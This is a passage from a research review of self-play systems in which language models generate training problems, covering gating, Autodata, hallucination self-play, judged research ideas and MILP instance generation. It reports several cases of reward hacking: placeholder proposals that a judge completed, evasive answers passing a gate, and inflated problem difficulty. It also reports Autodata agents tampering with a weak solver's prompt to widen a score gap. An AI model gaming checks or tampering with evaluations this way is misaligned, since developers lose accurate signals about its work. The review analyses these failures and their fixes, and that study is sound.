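The proposed explanation is that a grounded generator writes cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's attempts agree more easily on such programs, so it reaches full agreement in fewer steps. The solver's reward doesn't depend on the true output, so faster agreement doesn't mean faster learning. The generator's accurate checking affects only which programs it writes and gives the solver no signal that an answer is wrong.

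This explanation is hard to reconcile with the results when the gate is on. The solver then trains only on clean programs, meaning those that run and give repeatable outputs, and the same combination of a grounded generator and a self-consistency solver reached 0.67. Clean programs alone therefore can't cause the collapse. Perhaps they make the solver's answers agree faster, while the bad programs still in the pool lead to wrong answers. Testing that would require varying the share of clean programs separately from the generator's reward.

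The effect is also on how fast accuracy falls, not how far. Both Python runs ended near zero. In the small language, the solver finished at 0.38 with the grounded generator and 0.18 with the ungrounded one, so accurate checking coincided with a milder collapse there.

### A leaking gate

Real gates sometimes let bad items through, so Pu and colleagues tested partial gates, which admitted every program that passed the check and a random fraction of those that failed. Both roles used ungrounded rewards.

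A 5% leak means that 5% of failed programs get in, so the share of bad programs in the pool depends on how many fail. If 500 of 1,000 programs fail, 25 bad programs are admitted along with 500 good ones, and about 5% of the pool is bad. If 900 fail, 45 bad programs are admitted along with 100 good ones, and 31% of the pool is bad.

Trouble first appeared at the 5% leak, where the gap between the solver's agreement and its true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Its accuracy on test programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. The leaked programs themselves may account for part of the wider gap, because a solver can agree on an answer to a program that has no correct one. Pu and colleagues suggest that replaying older items protected the solver's accuracy, but they don't have a full explanation.

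Accuracy at predicting outputs was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average, which included easier and less closely related tests, was 0.329, up from 0.313 at the start. A developer who watched only that average would have missed that the solver had almost completely lost the skill it was practising.

A comparison with the strict-gate run, whose broader average reached 0.619, would have made the damage obvious, because the leaking run showed almost none of that improvement. At a 70% leak, the broader average finally fell below its starting value, but only from 0.316 to 0.305.

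Theory about noisy verifiers on fixed sets of tasks would have predicted more tolerance for bad programs. In self-play, the bad programs that get past the checks can also influence what the generator writes next, so they can lead to more bad programs.

Pu and colleagues also tried adding a leak after training had settled, keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then letting in 5% of failed programs. Accuracy matched that of the strict-gate run until about step 400. It was 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686. It's odd that the late leak did so much damage when the same leak from the start did almost none. Pu and colleagues don't report repeated runs of either experiment, so chance could explain some of the difference.

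### Running out of new programs

The strict gate didn't keep training productive forever. Late in the run with ungrounded rewards, only about 0.7% of the generator's output entered the pool. The consequences were clearest in the run with grounded rewards, where the solver learned quickly for the first 160 steps while new programs were arriving, improved more slowly until about step 440 by practising on old ones, and then stopped improving.

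Pu and colleagues argue that an overly strict gate does not explain why only 1% of output entered the pool. Letting in up to 20% of failed programs did not noticeably increase that share. If failed checks had been keeping out the other 99%, a 20% leak would have admitted about a fifth of it. The share rose only at leak rates where training had already collapsed.

They instead attribute the shortage to a requirement that a program's difficulty match the solver's level, and to the generator's limited ability to invent new problems. The first reason needs more detail, because their definition of the gate includes no such requirement. But the leak results suggest that loosening the validity check wouldn't have produced a useful supply of new programs. They recommend adding outside tasks periodically or planning the curriculum better.

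### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters the training pool matters more than how the reward scores it. Their Python results strongly support this for the rewards they tested. No reward came close to making up for a missing gate, and the difference between 0.67 and 0.007 is too large to dismiss as noise. In the small language, though, which ungated solvers collapsed depended on the reward. A grounded solver scored 0.58 without the gate, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.60 a self-consistency solver scored with it.

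The experiment also used a narrow range of rewards for the generator, all versions of 1 − p. None included Absolute Zero's rule that unsolved items get zero reward or its penalty for programs that fail the checks. VHG likewise builds validity into the reward, giving zero for a rejected maths problem. The experiment didn't test whether a reward that builds in validity could keep a generator's output sound with the pool left open.

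The gate also depends on knowing what the programs do. A self-consistency solver was not given the right answers, but running the programs in Python had already removed those that crashed or gave two different outputs. Informal maths questions and essays have no equally reliable check. Pu and colleagues tested only one 4-billion-parameter model, so the results may also differ for larger models that are better at writing programs or recognising unpredictable ones.

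Most importantly, their gate tests whether a program's output is repeatable, not whether predicting it is worthwhile. A program could scramble a number with a thousand rounds of multiplication and remainders, then return which quarter of the range the result falls in. It would always pass the gate, but a solver that couldn't do the arithmetic would have to guess among four answers, so the generator would again earn a high reward from lucky guesses.

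One of Absolute Zero's examples shows how little the checks reveal about a program's merit. The generator tried to write a problem that needed "deep algorithmic reasoning" about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list. The function fills a grid in a zigzag pattern, and its comments discuss factorials and prime numbers. But the output depends only on the list's length, so any list of 20 items is a correct answer. Finding the length still takes some reasoning, but most of the apparent complexity is irrelevant to the problem.

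Zhao and colleagues found that the generator's programs became more complex and varied over training. They were also slightly more complex, on average, than the solver's versions of the same functions. In one case, a Llama model's reasoning began with a plan to "Design an absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function". A single example doesn't show that the reward caused this, and the generator's instructions had already asked for difficult programs.

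Zhao and colleagues tried to make programs harder by requiring them to build on earlier ones. Given an earlier function g, the generator often wrote a new function f that simply returned g(x), which satisfied the requirement but added no difficulty. They suggested rejecting programs whose output was the same as g's, but left that for later work.

Other research on code also suggests that valid problems are not always useful. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained a model to create and then fix bugs. They point out that unit tests can confirm a fix is correct without showing that the bug is realistic. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* used the same three kinds of task as Absolute Zero, and found that the amount a model could learn from the tasks it generated varied substantially from one round to the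 next.

The reward can still matter once a gate is in place. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) covers problems that ask for the best solution under given constraints. The generator earns nothing unless standard optimisation software can solve its problem. It then earns more if its own code finds the same optimum and if the problem's structure is useful for training, which the system judges partly from problems that the solver currently finds moderately hard. Replacing this graded reward with a pass-or-fail one lowered performance, and so did using a reward based on the solver's pass rate. The bloated "or" theorems that got past Lean's perfect proof checking are another example of the reward mattering despite a gate.

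## Autodata and questions that separate weak from strong solvers

Formal theorems and most short programs can be checked exactly, but a question about a research paper or a client's legal problem can't. One substitute for an exact check is to give the question to a second, stronger solver, whose success is evidence that the question has an answer. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which an AI agent keeps revising its instructions to a question writer until a strong solver does well on the questions and a weak one does badly. The questions then become training data for the weak solver.

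The system relies on the weak–strong gap, the same quantity that PAIRED's maze generator maximised under the name of regret. Unlike PAIRED, Autodata never updates the generator's weights. Only the instructions change.

### How a question gets accepted

For computer science, the system starts from a published paper. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, prompts the generator for a question about it. The generator reads the paper and writes a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria for grading answers. A verifier rejects the question if it tests recall, if the context gives away the answer, or if the rubric is malformed.

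The weak solver then answers three times, seeing the context and the question but not the paper. A judge scores each answer against the rubric. If the weak solver does badly enough, the strong solver also gets three attempts. Both solvers are Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba. The weak one has 4 billion parameters and the strong one has 397 billion. Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, fills all the other roles.

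The system accepts a question if

- the weak solver averages below 0.50,
- the strong solver averages at least 0.65, and
- the gap between them is at least 0.20.

The first two conditions already guarantee a gap of more than 0.15, so the third matters only when the weak solver scores above 0.45. For example, averages of 0.48 and 0.66 satisfy the first two conditions but not the third. The orchestrator prompt that Kulikov and colleagues publish has looser limits. It allows the weak solver to score up to 0.65 and requires the strong solver to score between 0.60 and 0.95.

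After a rejection, the orchestrator tells the generator which earlier questions were too easy, which were too hard for the strong solver and which failed the verifier, then asks for an entirely new question from a different angle. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average. In a sample of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the weak solver scored too high and 13% because the strong solver couldn't answer reliably either.

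### What the gap rules out

The strong solver's minimum rejects questions that defeat both solvers, such as those with no answer, and the weak solver's limit rejects trivial ones.

A wrong answer key can reverse the gap between weak and strong solvers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 benchmark items. For each item, they tested whether the answers better fit a curve on which the most able models agree with the key or one on which they disagree. Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence for disagreement, 95% had wrong keys. This check is not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by weighing the judgements of other strong models.

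Land and Bikel also found an exception, a model trained to score other models' answers that agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them. If the strong solver had learned errors this way, questions with wrong keys could pass the gap test. Autodata's generator and strong solver come from different companies, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

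### What it lets through

The strong solver's advantage could come from better reasoning or just from better memory, and the gap between the two solvers doesn't show which. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Among the 16 models in their main analysis, the number of parameters and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

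Neither of Autodata's solvers sees the paper, so a question about one of its results may favour the larger model only because it remembers more. Both models probably don't know the figures from an obscure paper, in which case the strong solver misses its minimum score and the question is rejected. The risk is greater with well-known papers, or when the rubric gives the strong solver enough marks for general points to reach 0.65 without the figure.

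A question can also pass Autodata's check by luck, since each solver makes only three attempts. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the maths problems that a small model solves at most 10% of the time. They selected sets of problems using separate batches of attempts, then measured overlap by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimated that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. Rubric scores contain more information than a pass or a fail, so Autodata's three attempts are less inadequate than this comparison implies.

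The risk of accepting a question by chance is easier to calculate for the version of Autodata that writes scientific questions with a single right answer. It gives each solver four attempts and accepts a question if the weak solver gets at most one right and the strong solver at least three. Suppose the two solvers are equally good at a question, each with a 50% chance per attempt. Each condition then holds with probability 5/16, so the question passes about 10% of the time. An agent that tried seven such questions would have a 51% chance of getting at least one accepted. The instructions tell the orchestrator to avoid answers that are bare integers, because solvers can guess them.

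For computer science, there is some evidence that luck was not a large factor in the weak solver's low scores on accepted questions. If those questions had only looked hard because of unlucky attempts, the weak solver would have done better on new attempts. It scored 0.366 on 100 held-out Autodata questions, below its average of 0.458 on accepted questions when the system created them. Kulikov and colleagues don't report a similar retest for the strong solver.

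### Telling the weak solver to be weak

Kulikov and colleagues report that some agents tried to widen the gap between the weak and strong solvers by cheating, for instance by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak.

Suppose both solvers score 0.8 on a question. If an instruction to do badly lowers the weak solver's score to 0.3, the gap becomes 0.5 and the question meets all three thresholds without any change to its text. No other formula based on the two scores would catch this, because the weak solver's score no longer reflects its ability. The question may be sound, but it is too easy to be useful.

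Kulikov and colleagues responded by putting more constraints on the agents and keeping them to a rigid loop. In the published prompts, the computer-science orchestrator must use a specified evaluation program to test every question that passes the verifier. The orchestrator for scientific questions must not launch solvers itself or simulate their answers. The paper doesn't say which of these rules were added because of the tampering, or how often the tampering happened.

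They say the problem is only partly addressed and plan to investigate stronger safeguards, which they hope would also give agents more freedom to act and use tools. Meta had already said much the same in its April 2026 announcement of *Autodata*. A rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it. Running the solvers with fixed prompts on a system that the agent can't edit would be safer, though the agent could still include an instruction to answer badly in the question itself.

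### Questions about one number in one paper

Kulikov and colleagues describe a second problem that involves no tampering. Some computer-science questions and rubrics depended too heavily on particular experimental numbers from the paper instead of testing reasoning that applies elsewhere. These questions can be valid, with a definite answer and a correct rubric, but remembering how many points one method gained on one dataset is unlikely to help a solver with other papers.

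Autodata's feedback loop seems to push towards questions about specific details. The generator's first attempts were usually high-level summary questions, which the 4-billion-parameter solver handled easily. After feedback, it moved towards algorithmic steps, the effects of removing parts of a system, and numerical claims. Following an algorithm's steps can require reasoning, while recalling a number usually doesn't, but questions of either kind can produce the required gap between the weak and strong solvers.

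There is no count of the over-specific questions. The nearest figure comes from a sample of 687 scientific questions that Kimi-K2.6 sorted by type. It classed 52% as mainly reasoning, 20% as knowledge (answerable by recalling a fact or applying a known formula), and 28% as mixed.

### A wider gap from shorter questions

The comparison was with CoT Self-Instruct, an existing method in which the generator reasons and then writes a question, without feedback from solvers. The statistics for the computer-science questions were:

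| | CoT Self-Instruct | Autodata |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 |
| Question length, in characters | 723 | 619 |
| Rubric criteria | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The gap is wider largely because the acceptance rule discards questions without a wide one. The fall in length is more surprising, since VHG's integrals and the unguided theorem generator's statements both became longer. Several features of Autodata may explain the difference. Extra length can hurt the strong solver as well as the weak one. The generator also starts afresh after each rejection instead of elaborating on its last attempt, and the agent stops once a question meets the thresholds, so there is no reward for a larger gap. Nobody has tested which of these matters.

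More than 10,000 papers yielded about 2,800 accepted questions. A final quality check by Kimi-K2.6 then removed more than half of them for leaked references to the paper, contexts that were too short, or malformed rubrics, which left 1,300. The verifier was supposed to check every question for similar faults during the loop, so either the final check was stricter or the verifier was inconsistent. Kulikov and colleagues applied the same final check to the CoT Self-Instruct questions but don't give the failure rate, so we can't tell whether searching for a gap between weak and strong solvers made defects more common.

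They then trained the weak solver on 1,300 questions from each method and tested it on 100 held-out questions from each:

| Training questions | CoT Self-Instruct test | Autodata test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| CoT Self-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Autodata | 0.774 | 0.632 |

Training on Autodata questions gave better results than training on the other method's questions, even on the other method's test. But Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions and rubrics, scored the answers during training and graded both tests, so some of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that Kimi-K2.6 scores highly. This weakness matters more for systems where a model judge is the main source of reward.

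The advantage was much smaller on Principia, an outside benchmark of maths and physics problems used for the scientific questions. Average accuracy was 50.4% before training, 51.1% after training on CoT Self-Instruct questions and 51.5% after training on Autodata questions. Much of the benefit came from shorter reasoning. On held-out Autodata questions, 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right were ones the untrained model had failed to finish within its token limit.

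### Legal questions that were too hard

The legal version starts from a court opinion or similar document. The generator takes a legal principle from it and invents a new client whose problem depends on that principle. On questions generated with CoT Self-Instruct, the strong solver already scored far higher than the weak one, averaging 0.717 against 0.159, so most of the questions would have met the computer-science thresholds.

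They were poor training material all the same, because the weak solver often scored zero on every attempt. The training method, GRPO, reinforces or discourages each attempt according to its advantage, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) defines as

A = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If every attempt scores zero, every advantage is zero too. Ties are less common with partial credit than with pass-or-fail grading, but partial credit doesn't help when the solver earns no marks on any attempt.

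Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that reads the results of five attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong one, then decides whether the question would make good training data. The decision depends partly on whether the weak solver could learn from the question or has reached a "knowledge ceiling", meaning it lacks a fact that practice would not supply. This addresses the memory problem more directly than a numerical gap can.

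When the weak solver scores too low, the obvious shortcut is now to make the rubric more lenient, which raises the solver's scores without improving the question. The instructions warn against this and tell the judge to watch for fewer criteria, lower weights and looser wording. They also describe the acceptance criteria as a signal of quality, not a target to game.

| | CoT Self-Instruct | Autodata |
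|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Spread of the weak solver's scores, in points out of 100 | 7.9 | 12.6 |
| Question length, in characters | 1,569 | 900 |

The spread is the standard deviation of scores across attempts at the same question. It rose because fewer questions had scores of zero on almost every attempt. Kulikov and colleagues attribute the shorter questions to the judge's feedback, but their published instructions also require any question longer than 1,000 characters to be sent back, regardless of the judge's assessment.

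The weak solver then trained on 2,800 questions from each method. The test was PRBench-Legal, an outside benchmark with rubrics written by experts, and its harder subset. These are the scores given by GPT-5, which had no part in writing the questions or in the training:

| Model | PRBench-Legal | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver, untrained | 0.280 | 0.167 |
| Weak solver, CoT Self-Instruct questions | 0.377 | 0.253 |
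| Weak solver, Autodata questions | 0.441 | 0.315 |
| Strong solver, no extra training | 0.404 | 0.277 |

Kimi-K2.6 gave lower scores but also ranked the solver trained on Autodata questions first. This is stronger evidence than the computer-science result because it uses an outside benchmark and a separate grader. It doesn't prove that narrowing the gap caused the improvement, because the loop also changed the length and style of the questions. The instructions also named PRBench-Legal and described its questions, so some of the gain may come from the training questions resembling the test.

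Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using the gap as a reward. Rewarding a generator for the largest possible gap would have favored the CoT Self-Instruct questions, which were worse for training.

### Optimising the agent's own instructions

Kulikov and colleagues also built an outer loop that rewrites the prompts of the computer-science system. It keeps a collection of prompt versions and scores each by the share of its questions that separate the two solvers. It picks a version to modify with probability proportional to exp(score/0.1), so a version that scores 0.8 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.6. The loop tries the chosen version on some papers, then one agent looks for the causes of failure and another edits the prompts. The new version joins the collection only if it scores higher than the version it was edited from on a separate set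 of papers.

After 233 iterations, the share of questions that met the looser criteria had risen from 62.1% to 79.6%. These criteria required the weak solver to average at most 0.65 with no attempt above 0.75, the strong solver to score between 0.60 and 0.95, and the gap between them to be at least 0.20. Some of the rise may be due to selection, because the optimiser kept or discarded changes based on validation scores, though averaging repeated evaluations reduced the effect of luck.

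The outer loop rewards prompts for producing questions that separate weak from strong solvers. Its score does not measure whether a question tests general reasoning or improves the solver, and the reported gain is in the share of questions accepted, not in training results. Some of its changes were clearly useful, such as a stricter ban on contexts that reveal the answer and a fixed format that prevented scoring errors.

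Its change to the rubrics is harder to judge. It removed all criteria that deduct marks for errors, because they often misfired and lowered the strong solver's scores without improving separation. If the deductions were mistaken, removing them made the scores more accurate. But without deductions, an answer like the one that put Paris in Asia can make every required point, add a serious error and still get full marks.

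The optimiser also added a rule that questions must test knowledge specific to the paper. The generator had to treat a question as too easy if a solver could answer it correctly without reading the paper. The rule was meant to stop the weak solver from earning high scores with plausible generic answers, as it had been doing. But neither solver reads the paper, and the strong one must still score at least 0.60. Taken literally, the rule excludes questions that a good solver could work out from the context, and favours those where the strong solver remembers the paper or collects enough partial credit.

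That favours questions about particular numbers, but there is no evidence that the rule caused the ones Kulikov and colleagues found. They don't say which prompts produced those questions, and the ordinary loop was already moving towards numerical claims. The published generator prompt still requires the negative criteria that the optimiser removed, which suggests the main set of questions came from the earlier instructions. Counting over-specific questions before and after the rule was added would show whether it made them more common.

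### Dropping the strong solver

Requiring the strong solver to succeed also limits how hard the questions can be, which is a serious drawback when writing a test for the best available models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026), another Meta project, adapted the Autodata loop to write such a test and dropped the requirement. Its agent uses Muse Spark 1.1 to write sets of ten research tasks and tries to make them hard for both that model and a weaker one.

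They point out that impossible tasks would then be the easy way to get low scores, so they added other guardrails. Before any solver attempts the task, the agent must supply a reference solution that scores at least 0.9 under its own grading program. A judge then gives five verdicts, on whether the tasks measure what they are meant to, are correct, are feasible, are useful, and are acceptable overall. The next revision can build only on a version that passes all five.

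In one run, the tasks were to decide whether an author's reply had resolved a reviewer's criticism. The fifth version had the lowest solver score so far, 47.4 out of 100, but the judge found it infeasible. The loop went back to the third version, and by the eighth the solver score had fallen to 43.5, with all five verdicts positive.

Li and colleagues also tested the tasks on models outside the loop, whose results the agent never saw. One of these, from Nvidia, scored 39.1 on the selected version, so the tasks' difficulty did not come only from quirks of the two models the agent had been working against. But a model outside the loop would also fail an impossible task. Ruling out impossible tasks depends on the reference solution and the judge, which was again Muse Spark 1.1.

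## Items scored by a detector, a judge or a solver's effort

Most of the rewards described so far depend on how often a solver gets the right answer, or how many marks it earns. Developers can also reward a generator for text that gets past a detector, ideas that a judge approves, or problems that take software a long time to solve. Generators exploit these rewards too, and the form of the degenerate items depends on what scores them.

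### Hallucinations with nothing false in them

Language models sometimes contradict the documents they are summarising or quoting, or add claims the documents don't support. Researchers call these errors faithfulness hallucinations. Training a model to detect them takes many labelled examples, which are expensive to collect by hand, so Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a generator to hallucinate on purpose. The generator receives a question and some relevant passages and is prompted to write a plausible but incorrect answer. A detector then reads the passages and the answer and lists anything unsupported. Both models start from the same small model.

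The detector takes the solver's place. It examines each answer ten times, and p is the share of runs in which it reports a hallucination. The generator's reward is 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0, the same formula Absolute Zero used for programs. The system labels everything the generator writes as hallucinated, and the detector later trains on those labels.

The generator learned to ignore its instructions and write faithful answers. The detector rarely reported a hallucination in these answers because they contained none, but the reward counted each correct verdict as a miss. Training on these false labels would then have taught the detector to flag accurate answers.

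To stop this, Yang and colleagues added a gate. An answer can earn a reward only if it meets at least one of two criteria:

- It leaves out the correct answer, which comes from the question-answering dataset. A text search looks for the answer itself, and a language model looks for other names for it.
- It mentions a person, place or other named entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages.

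The first criterion has a loophole, because a response can leave out the right answer without contradicting the passages. The generator began to refuse to answer or to write trivial and meaningless responses, which passed the gate but contained nothing for the detector to find. The prompt written to catch such responses includes an example about the year an English chemist died. An evasive answer names the chemist, William Crookes, and says when he was active but omits the year of his death, while a proper hallucination gives a wrong year.

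Yang and colleagues therefore set the reward to −1 for refusals, which they find with a list of keywords, and for evasive answers, which the base model identifies. They then tested versions of the generator with and without these guardrails on 500 held-out samples, and checked ten answers from each version by hand:

| Version | Real hallucinations among ten checked | Answers with a positive reward | Their average reward |
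|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and penalty | 9 | 91 of 500 | 0.288 |
| Gate only | 7 | 277 of 500 | 0.333 |
| Penalty only | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |
| Neither | 0 | 500 of 500 | 1.000 |

Without the gate, the generator scored perfectly on its own reward but produced no hallucinations in the sample. With both guardrails, the average reward was 0.288, which means the detector still caught the retained answers about 71% of the time.

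The reported averages of 1.000 don't fit the published formula, which has a maximum of 0.9. The formula gives 0 to an answer that the detector never flags and 0.9 to one that it flags once in ten runs. Plain 1 − p would give 1.000 to an answer that is never flagged, so these runs may not have used the rule for p = 0. If they didn't, the ablation doesn't show how well that rule would have worked without the gate.

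The evidence for the penalty is weaker, since the hand-checked counts, nine against seven, differ by only two answers. The penalty also cut usable answers by two-thirds. If the hand-checked shares applied to all the retained answers, the gate alone would have supplied about 194 real hallucinations and both guardrails together about 82. The smaller set would have a higher share of real hallucinations, but Yang and colleagues don't compare detectors trained on the two sets.

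The complete system does improve the detector. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 hallucination-detection tasks, the average score of a detector built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With a frozen generator, it reached 83.3 after the first round but fell to 73.6 after the second. Continuing to train on a fixed generator's output made the detector much worse, whereas freezing the theorem generator in Self-Guided Self-Play only left the solver short of suitable practice.

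### Placeholders that the judge filled in

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. The model receives a research question drawn from a published machine-learning paper and proposes a method to answer it. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, receives the question, the proposal and the original paper's abstract. It awards 1 if the proposed method matches the one in the abstract and 0 otherwise.

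This reward measures match rather than difficulty. No solver is involved, and the generator gains nothing by making its output harder. The case is relevant to problem generators because many of them, including VHG when it writes general maths problems, also rely on a language model to assess their output.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply to near 1.0 by epoch 11. The generator had learned to write "... your answer here ..." in place of an idea, so the higher reward didn't reflect better ideas. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning about the proposal. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a close match and awarded 1.

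The generator's instructions included a template with filler text in the space for the idea, which may be why it sometimes produced filler itself. Genuine proposals nearly always earned 0 at that stage, so when a placeholder earned 1, the generator quickly learned to produce more of them.

Salimi and colleagues discovered the fault by reading training samples that had received a reward of 1. The reward curve alone would have looked like a breakthrough. They had already found less dramatic tricks by reading outputs, such as very long proposals, irrelevant detail and ideas too vague to be wrong.

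They fixed the problem by changing the judge. Its published instructions now say that if the proposal is only a placeholder, the judge must not create an idea and should end the discussion. They also replaced the single judge with two analysts who debate the match and an evaluator who decides. To compare judges, they used 177 proposals labelled by seven experts, including some that had exploited earlier judges:

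| Judge | Accepted proposals that were real matches | Real matches that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 85% | 49% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% |

The new judge gives no reward to 70% of the proposals that deserve one. Salimi and colleagues accept this because withholding a deserved reward does less harm than giving an undeserved one, which can teach the generator a trick.

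The perfect score in the first column is based on few cases. The judge's overall accuracy of 78%, together with the other figures, implies that it accepted only about 17 of the 177 proposals. A judge that was wrong in one acceptance out of ten would still make no mistakes in 17 acceptances about one time in six. Salimi and colleagues also tried more than 50 prompting strategies and compared their designs on the same proposals, so the winner's score is probably somewhat inflated.

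Telling the judge not to fill in blanks deals with obvious blanks, but if a proposal is incomplete in a less obvious way, the judge could still supply the missing step from the abstract. Likewise, a verifier that reads a maths problem beside its solution might supply a condition that the problem leaves out. One remedy would be to first have a model restate the proposal without seeing the abstract, so that it can't copy the missing step.

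Training with the revised judge seems to have produced better ideas. Experts rated proposals for 30 open research questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and the trained generator averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model. It also scored higher on likely effectiveness (3.38 to 2.93) but slightly lower on feasibility. However, the trained generator wrote ten proposals for each question and picked one as the most novel, which accounts for some unknown part of the gain.

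### Problems that make a solver search

In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator, OptiScribe, according to how much work a conventional solver had to do. Such a solver can't fill in missing information or be persuaded. OptiScribe writes mixed-integer linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a total, such as the lowest cost, when some of the decisions must be whole numbers. Companies use them for scheduling and logistics.

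In one small example, two depots must supply 30 units to three customers. The first depot costs 20 to open and can ship 28 units, while the second costs 70 and can ship 32. The cheapest plan opens both and costs 144, including delivery.

A solver starts by allowing fractional decisions. In the example, it opens 14/15 of the first depot and 1/15 of the second, for a total cost of about 80. A real plan can't open part of a depot, but this total is a lower bound on what any real plan costs. The solver then raises the bound by adding cuts, which are constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any real ones. If a gap remains, it divides the problem into cases, such as the second depot being open or closed, and treats each case the same way. Each case is called a node, and a hard problem can require thousands.

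The number of nodes has advantages over a pass rate as a measure of difficulty. The solver never trains, so 1,000 nodes means the same amount of search throughout a run. The solver also proves which answer is best, so the method doesn't need an answer key that could contain errors, and the generator gets no reward for problems that a solver can only guess at.

But a generator could raise the number of nodes without writing a better problem, for instance by making the problem bigger or writing the constraints badly. Suppose a closed depot must ship nothing. A tight constraint limits each delivery to the customer's demand, multiplied by 1 if the depot is open and 0 if it is closed. A loose one only limits the depot's total shipments to 1,000 times that number, so a solver that allows fractions could ship all 30 units by opening 3% of a depot. Both versions allow the same real choices, but the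 loose one gives the solver a much worse starting bound. Similarly, the way the generator wrote VHG's untidy integrals could add to their apparent difficulty.

#### Closing the shortcuts

Singla and colleagues use the reward

R = V × (0.70H + 0.15S + 0.15D).

V is 1 if the problem passes a validity gate and 0 if it doesn't. H measures hardness, S measures how close the problem is to the requested size, and D measures how unusual its structure is among the valid problems in the same batch. Three-quarters of H comes from the logarithm of the number of nodes, capped at 5,000 nodes. The rest comes from the gap between the solver's bound and the best answer, capped at 10%. The reward uses the gap that remains after the solver adds its first cuts, so weaknesses that cuts can repair add little to the reward.

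To pass the gate, a problem must have a best answer that the training solver, SCIP, can find within 20 seconds and 50,000 nodes. Problems that are impossible or too hard for SCIP therefore get no reward. The gate also rejects problems with features that make them look hard, including variables with no upper limit, loose constraints like the one above, and coefficients that differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

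The size is not strictly fixed, but exceeding it is expensive. The formula is

S = exp(−3 × |n − n\*| / n\*),

where n is the number of variables and n\* is the middle of the requested range. A problem twice as big as requested has S = 0.05, which lowers its reward by about 0.14. To make up for that through nodes alone, it would need about ten times as many. When the trained generator wrote problems with 351–500 variables, they typically took 2.6 times as many nodes as its problems with 171–225 variables for depot planning, and seven times as many for max-cut, a puzzle about dividing a network into two groups. Oversized problems therefore usually wouldn't pay. Output that runs past a length limit also earns nothing, because it is incomplete.

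#### Harder for other solvers too

A generator trained against one solver might learn that program's particular weaknesses. Singla and colleagues checked for this by giving the problems to two other solvers, the commercial program Gurobi and HiGHS. The table shows the median number of nodes for problems with 171–225 variables, the largest size used in training:

| Problems | SCIP (used in training) | HiGHS | Gurobi |
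|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, untrained generator | 224 | 277 | 58 |
| Depots, trained generator | 391 | 491 | 69 |
| Max-cut, untrained generator | 81 | 41 | 36 |
| Max-cut, trained generator | 364 | 158 | 982 |

The trained generator's problems were harder for all three, although its depot problems were only slightly harder for Gurobi. At 351–500 variables the increase was larger, from 69 nodes to 176. The share of depot problems that were valid and solvable also rose, from 87% to 97% at the size in the table.

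An earlier version of the system, which based its reward on the gap before cuts and used HiGHS as its training solver, had done worse on this test. The generator wrote loose constraints and left 67–95% of the variables without an upper limit. Much of the apparent difficulty was specific to HiGHS, which could solve at most 6% of these problems without dividing them into cases, while SCIP could do so for 33–57% and Gurobi for 38–49%.

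The reward may not be the only reason. The prompt for that version included an instruction to use constraints that switch a whole group of variables on and off, a suggested multiplier of 1,000, and an example with unlimited variables. Before training, SCIP and Gurobi could solve 85–98% of the generator's problems without dividing them, so training also made the problems somewhat harder for these other solvers. The two versions of the system differ in prompt, reward and solver, so comparing them doesn't reveal how much changing the reward helped.

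The final version never learned to write hard knapsack problems, which are about packing items into containers. Their median was three to five nodes with or without training, probably because so few of them needed a search that the reward gave the generator little to learn from. The generator also controlled size less well beyond the sizes used in training. When it was asked for 351–500 variables, only 56% of its depot problems and 75% of its max-cut problems were in that range.

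Singla and colleagues also found a trade-off between hardness and variety. When they removed the D term in a version based on a smaller model and gave its weight to hardness, the problems needed more nodes at every size, but their difficulty covered a narrower range.

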